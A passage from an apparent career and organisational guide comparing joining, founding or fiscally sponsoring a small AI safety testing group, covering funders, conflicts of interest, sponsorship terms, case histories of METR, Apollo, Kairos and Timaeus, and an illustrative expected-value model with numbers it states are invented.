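All these speakers were trying to attract people to grantmaking, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage. Coefficient wrote in September that it was "hiring aggressively", but by mid-October its careers page listed no open roles, perhaps because it had filled them. An older comment also suggests that a lack of staff was never the only limit. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Coefficient when it was still called Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical work. But when he and his colleagues looked for opportunities they were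 missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start.

Much more money may be coming. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and that its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of theirs, worth $112 billion at the listing price. By comparison, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that philanthropists had given less than $5 billion in total to AI safety by mid-2026.

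Most of the new money will probably go to other causes, such as global health. It will also take time to arrive, because many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and somebody then has to decide where the money goes. Leicht fears that donors to US policy work will find only a few organisations able to use their money, and will either overload them or hold back. The four have six months of savings, so they shouldn't plan around gifts that may come in summer.

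### What plentiful money changes

In the first comparison of joining with founding, founding led to twelve tests in total, one fewer than joining, because the host lost a grant to the four and that meant three fewer tests from the host. If the funder can afford to fund both, the host keeps those three tests and founding leads to fifteen, two more than joining.

The application still uses somebody's time, though. Suppose a grantmaker spends a week on it that she would otherwise have spent on another group, with a 40% chance of finding a project worth four tests. That costs 1.6 tests on average. If a senior researcher at the host also loses one test's worth of time advising the four, the total is 12.4, and joining is slightly better again. A funder who can decide from a short form might lose only 0.2 tests' worth of time, which would put founding back in front, at 13.8. (These numbers are invented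 too.)

An hour of a mentor's time may therefore be worth more to the field than $10,000. The four can take up less of other people's time by asking for a small grant first, and by sending a grantmaker two pages and their trial results instead of asking her to help design the plan.

Money is also plentiful at only some funders. In July 2026, grantmaking.ai, a project under Manifund, divided a fixed $1 million among 33 of 581 applicants. If the four had won the average grant of about $30,000, other applicants would have received that much less. By contrast, SFF expected its 2026 main round to give at most $28 million but recommended $63 million. Before assuming that their grant would take no money from other applicants, the four should ask each funder whether it has a fixed sum to divide and what limits the number of grants it makes.

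### What a grant or a refusal proves

Funders often decide in a hurry. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) recalls that he spent well over the required hours as a recommender for SFF but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb.

Suppose that one plan in five is good, and that a hurried reviewer funds half of the good plans and a fifth of the others. A grant then raises the chance that a plan is good from 20% to 38%, and a refusal lowers it to 14%. The group of four ran their own trial, which was right four times in five. A pass raised the chance from 20% to 50% and a failure lowered it to 6%, so they should trust a well-run trial more than this funder's decision.

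A refusal means even less when many good projects compete for few grants. If a fifth of grantmaking.ai's 581 applications were good, about 116 good ones competed for 33 grants. Even if every grant went to a good project, 15% of the rejected applications would still have been good. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects got no money from the round.

Personal networks make both a grant and the lack of one weaker evidence of a plan's quality. In 2023, an unknown group with nobody to refer it to Cotra could miss out on funding before anyone had judged its work. A reviewer can also be too generous to founders she knows. If she funds 60% of their good plans and 40% of their weak ones, a grant raises the chance that a plan is good only from 20% to 27%.

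Some funding decisions have little to do with the applicant's plan. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs SFF's grant process, wrote in September 2026 that that year's round had caused confusion and delays. His company had not advanced some applications that the fund's own evaluators wanted to support.

A second grant would raise the 38% to 61% if the second reviewer judges independently, but it adds no evidence if she simply trusts the first. Several of these funders share donors. Moskovitz is a main donor to Coefficient, paid for nearly half of SFF's 2026 main round and is a named funder of Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, paid for the rest of the SFF round and also supports Lightcone Commons. BlueDot has a large grant from Coefficient. The evaluators at these bodies differ, so their agreement is still some evidence, but three refusals may reflect one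 donor's priorities.

Habryka doubts that full-time grantmakers judge projects especially well. In his podcast with Chen, he argued that they suffer from not experiencing the work themselves. This argument favours Lightcone Commons, the platform he set up, which uses part-time evaluators. His warning is still reasonable for a group whose plan depends on how public offices buy software, which an AI safety grantmaker may have no experience of.

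After a refusal, the four should ask whether anyone assessed the plan and, if so, which claim that person doubted. They can learn nothing about the plan from "We ran out of time." "No regulator would change a decision because of this" is a serious objection, which they can put to the five public bodies they contacted during the trial. If a grant arrives after the trial has failed, the stop rules should still apply.

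### When the money comes from AI companies

If the four test an office agent made by Anthropic, a regulator may ask whether their funder owns Anthropic shares, and quite possibly it does. Shapira (2026), a recommender for SFF that year, writes in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that Tallinn led an early investment in Anthropic and is one of its largest shareholders. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz had an Anthropic stake worth an estimated $500 million, but none in OpenAI. Their main fortune comes from Facebook, whose owner, Meta, also develops AI models.

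Even if a funder never interferes, the four might soften a finding because they hope to have their funding renewed, and a reader can't tell whether they did.

The amount of money available also depends on AI companies' success. TNW points out that if AI shares fall, the budget for scrutinising AI companies shrinks just as the case for scrutiny gets stronger. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of the roughly five people whose comments Chen collected got an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher.

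An 80% fall would cut the Anthropic founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion. That is over four times everything philanthropists had given to AI safety by mid-2026, so a crash would not necessarily leave the field without money. But a group whose donor had promised shares could still lose its grants. Another of Chen's commenters suggested that funding would be much less valuable after a crash anyway, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. This is less convincing for the four, because public offices would keep using the agents they had already bought.

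Some funders have tried to reduce their financial ties to AI companies. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, so that any large gain would go to philanthropy. They no longer profit personally, but the vehicle still has more to give away when Anthropic's shares rise. Coefficient went further in October 2026. When it invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, the shares now go by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so neither Coefficient nor its main donors gain if the company does well. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, but the four can't apply to it without an invitation. They can apply to the GTR AI Safety Fund, which draws on €50 million from Jan Beckers, a German technology investor. His money doesn't come from an AI company's founders or staff, though as a technology investor he may well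 own AI shares.

The four can't ensure that all their funders have no financial ties to AI, but they can reduce the risks. They should refuse money from the maker of any product they test. When they publish results, they should list their other funders alongside them, with any stakes in AI they know those funders hold. Each grant agreement should state that the funder can't delay or change a report. They should also ask for a year's money at the start, so that they already have it if share prices fall.

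If the only offer comes from a large Anthropic shareholder, the four could take it, but it would be better to include Anthropic's agent in the test and have someone with a different funder rerun that part. If they tested only other companies' agents, a regulator might suspect them of sparing Anthropic.

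## Arrangements between joining and full independence

If a funder gives the four $300,000 for a year's work, someone has to receive the money, employ them and be accountable for their work. They could found an organisation or join the host's staff, but an existing body can also take on some of these responsibilities and leave the rest to the group. The table shows the usual division, though a written agreement can change most of it.

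| Arrangement | Who employs the staff | Who holds the money | Who sets the agenda | Who owns the results | Who carries the legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team hired whole | Host | Host | Host | Host | Host |
| Sponsorship, Model A | Sponsor | Sponsor | Group, within the sponsor's rules | Sponsor, unless both agree otherwise | Sponsor |
| Sponsorship, Model C | Group | Sponsor, which passes it on as grants | Group, within the terms of the grant | Group | Almost entirely the group |
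| Employment through another body | That body | Depends on the grant | Group | Depends on the contract | That body as employer, the group for the rest |
| Joint project or contract | Each side its own | Each side its own share | Both, in the contract | Depends on the contract | Each side for its own work |
| Incubator | Usually the group | Group | Group, with advice | Group | Group |
| Project inside a host with an agreed exit | Host until the exit | Host until the exit | Project leader, with the host's consent | Host until it transfers them | Host until the exit |

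If a host hires the whole team, the team pays no fee, but the host's managers can change its plan. This suits the four if they would be content to do the host's work for a year. If they wouldn't, one of the other arrangements is safer than relying on an informal promise from the host not to interfere.

### Fiscal sponsorship and its price

American lawyers distinguish several forms of fiscal sponsorship, two of which matter most here. Under Model A, the project becomes part of the sponsor. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* explains that the project's assets, debts, rights and staff are all legally the sponsor's. Even the sponsor's fee is an internal charge, because it comes out of one of the sponsor's own funds. If the four fell out with a Model A sponsor, any money left in the project's account would belong to the sponsor.

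Superbloom (2026), which sponsors public-interest technology projects, publishes its terms for both forms. Under Model A, Superbloom has complete control over the project, bears full legal liability and owns whatever the project creates, unless the two sides agree otherwise in writing. For the four, that would include the test tasks and the scoring software. Under Model C, Superbloom accepts donations, passes them on to the project as grants and requires regular reports. The project can keep what it creates but bears nearly all the liability, so the four would probably want their own legal entity in case the maker of an office agent sued them over a report on its product.

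These labels don't determine how much freedom a project has. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) warns that some sponsors keep significant oversight and restrict how projects use their funds, while others allow more autonomy. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes one of the lighter arrangements. Convergence, a non-profit that does its own AI safety research, also hosts a handful of outside teams. It receives their grants, pays their staff, and does the accounts and tax filings. The teams do the research, raise the money and recruit their own people.

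Convergence charges about 7% of what a project spends. SparkWell also charges 7%, which covers monthly check-ins and some advice. Superbloom takes 10% of the first $500,000 of income in a year and 7% of the rest. Among general sponsors, Tides takes 9% of revenue, and Social Good Fund takes 8% under Model A or 6.5% under Model C within the US, plus $29 a month. Fees for government grants are higher because of the extra reporting, at 15% for Superbloom and Tides and up to 20% for Social Good Fund.

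A fee on spending is cheaper than the same percentage of income. To have $300,000 left to spend, the four would have to raise $321,000 with Convergence and about $333,000 with Superbloom. That fee of $21,000 to $33,000 is close to the $30,000 a year they would pay a member earning $5,000 a month to spend half her time on administration. So sponsorship roughly pays for itself if it saves that much time, but they would still have to recruit, raise money and report to funders themselves.

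Tides makes a stronger claim, that a well-run independent non-profit spends 20% to 30% of its revenue on administration and overheads. Tides sells sponsorship, and its figure probably includes costs that a sponsored project also pays, such as rent.

*How to accelerate your new EA organization with fiscal sponsorship* was also written by someone with an interest, a member of the sponsorship team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, but it is frank about the drawbacks. Fees are usually 6% to 10% of income, sometimes more, and a sponsor's rules can slow down decisions about money, hiring and travel. New groups tend to mind the rules less, because they have no system of their own yet and a workable one is better than a month spent choosing software. Sponsorship mainly saves time and tax. Depending on the country, a grant to an organisation without tax exemption, or to a personal account,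 may count as taxable income.

A commenter replied that small American groups should set up their own charitable corporation. If they expect no more than $50,000 in funding, they can apply for tax exemption on a short form. This may take a few months, but they don't have to give up a percentage of their donations. The four's budget is six times that limit, but they could still set up their own organisation and buy help from an operations agency such as Impact Ops, which handles administration but doesn't let groups operate under its legal status.

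Sponsors also turn projects away. Convergence wants a project to spend at least $100,000 a year, so a $50,000 grant for a trial would be too small. It also wants projects to start within six months and have strong funding prospects. It promises an answer within two weeks of a first call, and says it often refuses projects because of its own limited capacity. According to Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, Rethink Priorities received 71 expressions of interest after starting its programme in July 2022 and supported 12 projects. Some of those 12 may have been projects it launched itself. The four should therefore approach several sponsors while the grant application is pending. *Founder Toolkit* (2026) lists at least seven that work with AI safety projects, though one, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, mainly helps groups based at universities.

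The host could also act as sponsor, but it wants more engineers to run its own tests, which gives it a reason to redirect the four. A specialist sponsor has less reason to do so, because it earns its fee whatever they study. If they choose a specialist, they lose access to the host's computers and senior researchers, but they can regain some of that access through a contract with the host.

Before signing, the four should also ask whether the sponsor takes money from AI companies. They plan to refuse money from the maker of any product they test, but a regulator may not see much difference if that maker instead pays the sponsor that employs them.

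### Employment, contracts and incubators

Some organisations offer employment without the rest of sponsorship. They put a person on their payroll while a funder pays for the work, an arrangement known as *employer of record*. In Sweden, a national group in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) supported six people in a year through this service and sponsorship. One of them, a researcher, said the help enabled him to secure his grants. For the four, this arrangement could solve a problem with pensions or with a member who lives in another country. It wouldn't give the group a bank account or protect it if a report turned out to be wrong.

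Under a contract, the host might pay $40,000 for 200 test tasks from the four, or lend them computers in return for a joint report. METR contracted Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt for the investigation at OpenAI. Organisations can also run a programme together without merging, as Kairos and the research centre Constellation do with the Generator Residency, which brought 27 people to Berkeley for three months in summer 2026.

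The danger for a small group is having only one client. If the host's $40,000 is the only money the four have, they will find it hard to refuse the next job, and after three such jobs they will in effect be the host's test-writing staff, but without sick pay. The contract should also state whether they may publish or reuse the 200 tasks. If it doesn't, the host may reasonably assume it bought them outright.

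Incubators give temporary help and seldom employ anyone. Catalyze Impact matches co-founders, provides mentors and some initial funding, and ends with a period of in-person work together. Seldon Lab runs a 12-week programme in San Francisco for young companies, and 5050 runs a 12- to 14-week programme for scientists and engineers starting companies. A programme that invests in companies may want shares in return, so a non-profit group should ask about this before applying. The four already have a team and a plan, so their main reasons to apply are mentors, introductions and money.

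They would still need a sponsor or a legal entity when the programme ended, and usually more money. Catalyze's *Introducing 11 new AI safety organizations* lists the graduates of one round and the funding they sought. One, which predicted that over 99% of its employees would be AIs, wanted $400,000 for three technical co-founders and initial expenses.

A project can also start inside a host organisation that plans from the start to spin it out. The fullest published terms come from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supported AI safety student groups and decided in 2024 that a separate organisation could do this better. It hired Agustín Covarrubias to prepare one, then advertised for a second co-founder. CEA planned to spin the project out within four months, either as an independent organisation or under a fiscal sponsor. It would pay the co-founder for work done before then,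 probably $50 to $80 an hour for someone in the US. CEA didn't guarantee the project funding but expected to know by mid-July, and it didn't ask candidates to commit unless the funding came through.

These terms let the co-founder try the job at low risk, and the deadline made it harder for the project to become a permanent CEA department by default. If the four could get similar terms from their host, with six months' pay and a decision date, they could run their trial without using up their savings.

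### What to settle in writing

An informal understanding can last as long as everybody wants the same thing, but the host and the four should write down what happens if their aims diverge. The wording below is invented, and a lawyer should adapt it because charity and employment law differ between countries.

| Subject | Too vague | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of research | "The group will pursue its agenda in line with the host's mission." | "For twelve months the group works on the tests in Annex 1. Changes need both sides' consent. The host may ask each member for up to two days a month of other work." |
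| Publication | "The host will review reports before release." | "The host has ten working days to comment. It may require cuts only to protect confidential data, prevent misuse of a fault or avoid breaking the law. After that the group may publish." |
| Authorship | "The parties will share credit fairly." | "Reports name the group and everyone who did the work. On request, the host tells funders what each person did." |
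| Hiring | "The host will involve the group in recruitment." | "The group chooses its staff within its budget. The host may refuse a choice only on legal or financial grounds, within five working days." |
| Use of the host's name | "The group may describe itself as part of the host." | "Reports state that the host employs the team but did not direct the study. The host's logo needs its consent each time." |
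| Separation | "The parties will agree on exit arrangements if necessary." | "Either side may leave with three months' notice. If funders consent, unspent grants go to another charity that the group names. The group keeps its code, data and name." |

Under the vague wording, a project can fail even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the test for regulators needs 100 person-weeks, so four people working on it full-time would finish in 25 weeks. After four weeks, the host wins a large contract and asks each of them to spend two days a week on it until things calm down. At three days a week, the remaining 84 person-weeks of the test take another 35 weeks. The test is finished after 39 weeks, by which time the public body that wanted the results has already bought its agent. All the group's work was still in line with the host's mission.

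The sponsor takes a risk too. If it has 12 projects, and each has a 3% chance of publicly embarrassing it in any year, the chance that at least one does so is 31%. A sponsor that promised complete freedom may well start reviewing every project's work after the first scandal. The four are better off agreeing to a limited review now than having one imposed in a hurry just before their report is due.

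The host can also damage the group's credibility. If the host signs a contract with a company whose agent the four have just tested, readers will see the host's name on the report and wonder whether the four went easy on its client. The agreement should therefore require each side to tell the other before taking money from a company that the other is testing.

The separation clause is the easiest to neglect because it is awkward to raise in a first meeting. But under Model A the four begin with no legal claim to the money, the code or possibly even the project's name, so their position if they leave depends almost entirely on that clause. Before signing, they could check what would happen under it if a company threatened to sue over a draft and the sponsor wanted to drop the draft, or if two of the four resigned and the other two wanted to carry on elsewhere.

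### What became of four groups

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which had started as a small organisation for alignment theory under Paul Christiano. In 2022 the center hired Beth Barnes and incubated the team to explore independent testing of advanced models, according to Pulse Augur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. METR announced its plan to leave on 19 September 2023 and became a standalone non-profit on 4 December. It had about 31 full-time-equivalent staff in the 2025 tally, and by October 2026 six of its employees were working inside Anthropic. The separation made sense because a theory group and a testing group need different staff and different relations with AI companies. The case for separating is less clear for the four, whose host runs tests much like theirs.

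The CEA project became Kairos, founded in mid-2024. Its early support included an $886,285 grant from Open Philanthropy (*Kairos Project AI safety university group support*). Kairos was running programmes for hundreds of people when it advertised for its third employee, and it still had three employees in January 2026. Kairos (2026) reports that by September it had 12, aimed for 18 by the end of the year, and had raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy.

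Kairos says it can identify about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, based on an AI search and a manual check of each person. It gives some reasons for thinking that many of them owed their jobs to Kairos, but acknowledges that this is harder to establish. The announcement also advertises ten vacancies. The funding shows that Kairos convinced one large funder. During incubation, CEA seems to have contributed a salary, an existing programme to take over and a date for leaving, which is much more than the few weeks of advice an incubator provides.

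Apollo Research grew out of the fellowship programme MATS and used Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor. Apollo started in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers and estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. That June it received $1,535,480 for start-up costs, according to Good Ventures' *Apollo Research* (2023). By then, Rethink Priorities had the equivalent of five full-time staff supporting its sponsored projects, which also included the research organisation Epoch. Apollo had grown to about 19 people by the 2025 tally.

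In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits but has a stated public purpose. It had raised money from investors to build products for monitoring AI agents, while continuing its research and its tests of leading models. Apollo had to pay the non-profit for the intellectual property it wanted to take along. An outside firm set the value, but the announcement doesn't give the price. The non-profit's remaining funds were to support the same mission.

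Apollo also reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for directors independent of the company and its funders. These directors are allowed to put the mission before other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts about AI. Two directors out of six can't outvote the rest, so this is a modest safeguard unless they have powers that Apollo has not described. Apollo now hopes to sell tools to some of the kinds of company whose models it tests. In their open letter, the evaluators wanted embedded evaluators to avoid this sort of tie. If the four think they might sell their tests, they should tell funders at the start, as Apollo says it did, and include a method of valuing the software in the sponsorship agreement.

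Timaeus began with much less formal help. Stan van Wingerden met Jesse Hoogland at a conference in London. They then worked together in a shared office in Amsterdam, run by a Dutch effective altruism group, and talked there in the evenings about founding something. Van Wingerden said the office played a major role in starting the collaboration. The story comes from an organiser arguing for more local groups, who had reason to choose a favourable example.

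Timaeus was founded in October 2023 with four people and $145,000, less than half of what the four have in mind for the year's budget. It applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how models learn, to AI safety. At the end of its first full year it had eight people and about $2.5 million for 2025. By April 2026 it had about 20 people, mostly in Berkeley, Melbourne and London, and funding from Coefficient Giving, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, according to Timaeus (2026). No existing organisation was likely to hire all four founders to pursue such an unusual approach, so they had more reason to start their own than a group with a fairly standard plan would.

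### Closures and a takeover

Arkose tried to bring experienced machine-learning professionals into AI safety research, and held individual calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. It reported that 78% said the first call had sped up their involvement. It then closed for lack of money. One reader thought no other organisation was doing the same work and regretted that funders hadn't explained their decision. People may overstate the benefits of a free, friendly call they have just had, so the 78% doesn't show that the funders were wrong. Arkose's closure shows that a group can have a steady stream of users and favourable feedback and still fail to get enough funding to continue.

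Other projects closed because their plans failed. Coordinal Research wanted to build a platform that would run safety experiments automatically from a researcher's short description. Its founder wrote in 2026 that he had attempted too much with too few resources and slightly too much ego. The *Retrospective* of an earlier start-up, AISafety.com, attributes its failure to rapid advances in language models and the usual difficulties of start-ups. No sponsor could have prevented these failures. The four face the same risk if the makers of office agents start publishing good permission tests themselves.

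The closest thing to a merger in these histories is Kairos's takeover of two programmes: SPAR, which pairs newcomers with research mentors, and the Global Challenges Project, which runs workshops for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity. Kairos took over programmes rather than combining two whole organisations. SPAR has grown fivefold since, according to Kairos, the only source on how it fared afterwards. Still, a takeover can preserve a project whose founders would rather do something else. If the four's trial succeeds but they find they hate fundraising, they could give the method to the host and apply for the jobs running it.

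### Why these histories give no odds

All four groups have survived for at least two years and grown. That is almost no evidence about a new group's chances, because METR and Apollo come to mind precisely because they did well, and groups that break up after five months seldom publish an account of it. The April 2026 review of hiring found no solid count of how many AI safety organisations start each year or how many last. Its compiler guessed, without data, that the low tens start each year, that fewer survive and that perhaps only a few make a difference.

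A proper count would still not be enough to tell whether sponsorship helps, because sponsors choose whom to sponsor. Imagine 100 new groups, of which twenty are strong and have an 80% chance of lasting three years, while the other eighty have a 20% chance. A sponsor takes twelve, ten of them strong, and does not change their chances. On average, 70% of its projects survive, compared with 27% of the rest. The sponsor could truthfully advertise this difference and charge a fee, even though the difference comes entirely from which groups it chose.

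To learn more, somebody would have to list every group that applied to a sponsor or incubator in a given year, including those it narrowly rejected, and find out what had happened to them three years later. Rethink Priorities could have done this with its 71 expressions of interest. The four can do a very small version by asking a sponsor to name all its past projects, not only the famous ones. They could then call somebody from a project that closed and ask how long it took to get the leftover money out.

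## A complete comparison with numbers

The four can compare three options: joining the host as a team, founding their own organisation, or carrying out that organisation's plan as a sponsored project. The comparison covers all four people over two years and uses inputs invented for illustration. One unit is the output of an average researcher at the host in one year. In the baseline, as before, the four stay in their present jobs and the host hires as usual.

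### Joining the host

Suppose the host, which advertised two vacancies, agrees to create two more posts and take the whole team. The four are as productive as its average researcher, so over two years G = 8. A colleague gives up half her time to supervise them, so M = 1. Without the four, the host would have filled only the two advertised posts, with people about four-fifths as productive, so R = 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 3.2. If the four take the posts, those two people do other work in the field worth D = 1.2. The value of joining is then

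J = G − M − R + D = 8 − 1 − 3.2 + 1.2 = 5.0.

If the host would otherwise have spent the two extra salaries on computing worth one unit, R would be 4.2 and J would be 4.0.

### Founding an organisation

A new organisation may succeed or fail, so its value is an average of the two outcomes, minus the losses it causes elsewhere:

I = pS + (1 − p)F − C − H.

Here *p* is the chance of success, S is the value of a success and F is the value of a failure. S and F should count only work that nobody else would have done. C is displacement, and H is expected harm, which the unilateralist's curse tends to raise.

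The group has to define success before it can estimate *p*. *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, a funding proposal, set a target for at least 30% of the incubator's organisations to raise more than $1 million each within a year. A group could raise that much and still change nothing. For the four, success could mean that within two years several public bodies regularly use their tests to decide which agents to buy. Any other outcome would count as failure, including an organisation that survives and publishes reports few people use.

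Let p = 0.25, S = 20, F = 2, C = 1.5 and H = 0.5. Then

I = 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 2 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

S is the boldest guess. The four work eight years in total, so a success worth 20 makes each of those years as valuable as two and a half years at the host. That is possible if public bodies avoid dangerous agents that the host's tests would have missed. F is above zero because even a failed group may publish a few useful tests. H could represent a 5% chance of doing 10 units of harm. H doesn't replace the check for harm, and an action that fails that check is ruled out whatever the total.

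S should also cover the same two years as J. If the four count what a successful organisation would achieve in its fifth year, they should also count what they would be doing at the host by then.

With these inputs, a success is worth 18 after subtracting C and H, and a failure is worth 0, so the formula reduces to I = 18p. The founders would fail three times out of four, and in those cases they would do no more good than if they had stayed in their old jobs.

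### Running a sponsored project

A sponsor takes a fee and imposes some rules, so S falls to 18. The group spends less time on administration, so it gets more done even if the plan fails, and F rises to 3. The sponsor also questions risky publications, which halves H to 0.25. If *p* and C stay the same, the project is worth

0.25 × 18 + 0.75 × 3 − 1.5 − 0.25 = 5.0.

This happens to equal the value of joining. Sponsorship is better than founding when *p* is below about 42%. Above that, founding is better because the higher value of its success outweighs the sponsor's help after a failure.

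### What changes the answer

Founding matches joining when

p = (J + C + H − F) / (S − F).

With the inputs above, that is 5/18, or about 28%. The same formula gives the break-even point for sponsorship if you use the sponsored project's inputs. Both results depend heavily on whom the host would hire instead.

| Without the four, the host would have | J | Founding matches joining at | Sponsorship matches joining at |
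|---|---|---|---|
| Filled two posts (R = 3.2, D = 1.2) | 5.0 | 28% | 25% |
| Left all the posts empty (R = 0, D = 0) | 7.0 | 39% | 38% |
| Filled all four on the same terms (R = 6.4, D = 2.4) | 3.0 | 17% | 12% |

The group's own plan is the same in these rows. With *p* at 25%, joining is clearly better if the posts would have stayed empty, and clearly worse if the host would have filled all four. But if the posts would have stayed empty because the host lacked managers, M might be 3, which would bring J back to 5.0.

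Setting up an organisation also takes time. *I Started an AI Safety Research Org and Think These 7 Things* describes how the founder of Formation Research spent eight weeks working out what the organisation should do and applying for longer-term funding. *What New AI Safety Orgs Get Wrong About Operations* lists governance, basic administration, coordination and the order of hiring as common first-year problems. Its author spent 12 years helping young non-profits in other fields but is new to AI safety.

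If the four spend half a year setting up, they lose a quarter of their two years. Reducing S and F by a quarter, to 15 and 1.5, cuts the value of founding from 4.5 to 2.9 and raises its break-even point to 41%. If a sponsored project loses only two months, its value falls from 5.0 to 4.4. Sponsorship is about one and a half units better than founding in this case, mainly because the group starts sooner. This adjustment counts the set-up time twice if the four already allowed for it in their estimate of S.

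A larger S raises the value of founding just as quickly. With *p* at 25% and no time lost, founding matches joining when S is 22, only a tenth above the first guess. If S is 30, founding is worth 7.0. But if the four lose half a year, founding matches joining only if S, before subtracting that loss, is about 31.

### Why half a unit decides nothing

Half a unit is six months' work by one researcher. If the four had to choose now, with no other information, they should still take the option with the highest total. But a rise in *p* from 25% to 28% would close the gap between founding and joining, and nobody can estimate *p* that precisely. Measuring a 25% success rate to within three percentage points would require results from about 800 comparable groups. The 2025 tally of the field listed 116 organisations, most of which weren't comparable to the four.

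The charity evaluator GiveWell faces the same problem with much better data. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) gives a simplified estimate that bed nets in Uganda are worth 18 times as much as giving people cash, with a 25th to 75th percentile range of 7 to 27 times. The estimate includes a cut of a third because the grant may displace other funders' money, and the range for that cut alone is 14% to 58%. If C were likewise a third of the four's expected output of 6.5, it would be 2.2 instead of 1.5, and founding would be worth 3.8.

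The four can try a low and a high value for each input while leaving the others alone. These ranges are guesses too.

| Input | Low to high | Option affected | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 10% to 40% | Founding | 1.8 to 7.2 |
| S | 10 to 30 | Founding | 2.0 to 7.0 |
| R − D | 0 to 4 | Joining | 7.0 to 3.0 |
| C | 0.5 to 3 | Founding | 5.5 to 3.0 |
| F | 1 to 4 | Founding | 3.8 to 6.0 |
| G | 7 to 9 | Joining | 4.0 to 6.0 |
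| M | 0.5 to 2 | Joining | 5.5 to 4.0 |
| H | 0.1 to 1.5 | Founding | 4.9 to 3.5 |

The widest ranges come from *p* and S. R − D matters nearly as much, but the host can narrow its range by describing its other candidates. No one can narrow *p* and S this way, because they depend on what regulators, rivals and the makers of AI agents do over the next two years. Because the formula multiplies them, errors in both compound. If the four overestimate both by 50%, they will think founding is worth 10.5 when it is worth 4.5.

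The low, middle and high values of *p* and S give nine combinations. If all nine are equally likely, founding averages only 4.5 units, but it beats joining in three of them, by between 2.0 and 6.2 units. So whichever option the four choose, the other could easily turn out to be several units better.

One response is to rely on a pessimistic figure. Noah Haber, a winner of a contest GiveWell ran for its critics, suggested ranking programmes by something like the 20th percentile of their estimated value. GiveWell preferred to adjust each doubtful input and then use its best guess, because a fixed percentile would move its decisions further from what it believes. In one such adjustment, it counts only 13% of the income gain found in a well-known study of treating children for worms. GiveWell admits it doesn't know whether these adjustments bring its estimates closer to the truth, since it rarely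 observes the true values.

GiveWell's approach suits the four better. They estimate that founding fails three times out of four, so its 20th-percentile outcome is a failure however valuable a success would be. But GiveWell doesn't treat every difference between best guesses as important. Its older post *How uncertain is our cost-effectiveness analysis?* says that GiveWell's estimates play a large role when they show "robust and meaningful differences", and a gap of half a unit is neither robust nor meaningful.

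### Why founders overestimate *p* and S

Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, mostly by starting or buying a firm. On average, the owners rated their own chance of success at 8.1 in 10 and that of a business like theirs at 5.9 in 10. A third thought they were certain to succeed. Earlier studies suggested that fewer than half of businesses last more than five years under the same owner. Owners with little preparation were just as optimistic as the others.

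Half of these owners had been in business for at least a year, and people tend to rate a choice more highly once they have made it. The four should therefore make their estimates before anyone resigns. Some of the owners' optimism may have been justified, because the survey probably missed businesses that had already failed. The survey also didn't cover non-profits. Still, if the four's 25% is too high by the same ratio, 8.1 to 5.9, then *p* is 18% and founding is worth only 3.3.

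Founders also overestimate how large a success will be. *Optimism and Entrepreneurship*, from the British innovation foundation Nesta, cites research in which founders expected their staff to grow by 15.5% a year, while similar start-ups grew by 3%. Over two years, that is growth of a third rather than 6%. If the four's S includes the work of people they hope to hire, it may be too high for the same reason. Nesta explains that founders judge other people's businesses by how such businesses usually do, but judge their own by its particular ideas and talents. The four know how good their security researcher is, but they may forget that most failed groups had somebody good too.

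Even a group without this bias will tend to overestimate whichever option it chooses. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives the example of three options whose true values are all zero. If the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With errors twice as large, it would average 1.7, more than three times the gap the four are trying to interpret. The overestimate is largest when the options are close in true value, which still held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures in 2007.

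The effect also favours the most uncertain option. Suppose the four know that joining is worth 5.0. Founding is actually worth 4.5, but their estimate of it has a standard deviation of 3. Founding will look better than joining 43% of the time, and when it does, their estimate will average 7.2.

The usual remedy is to start from the results of similar groups and adjust only for differences that an outsider would accept. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), the April review of hiring, found no solid data on the survival or impact of AI safety organisations. The nearest substitute comes from charities in other fields. Samantha Kagel runs Ambitious Impact, a charity incubator. In Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), she says that about a quarter of its organisations close within two years. She thinks the rate could be higher, because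 the real failures are organisations that have "middling impact for too long".

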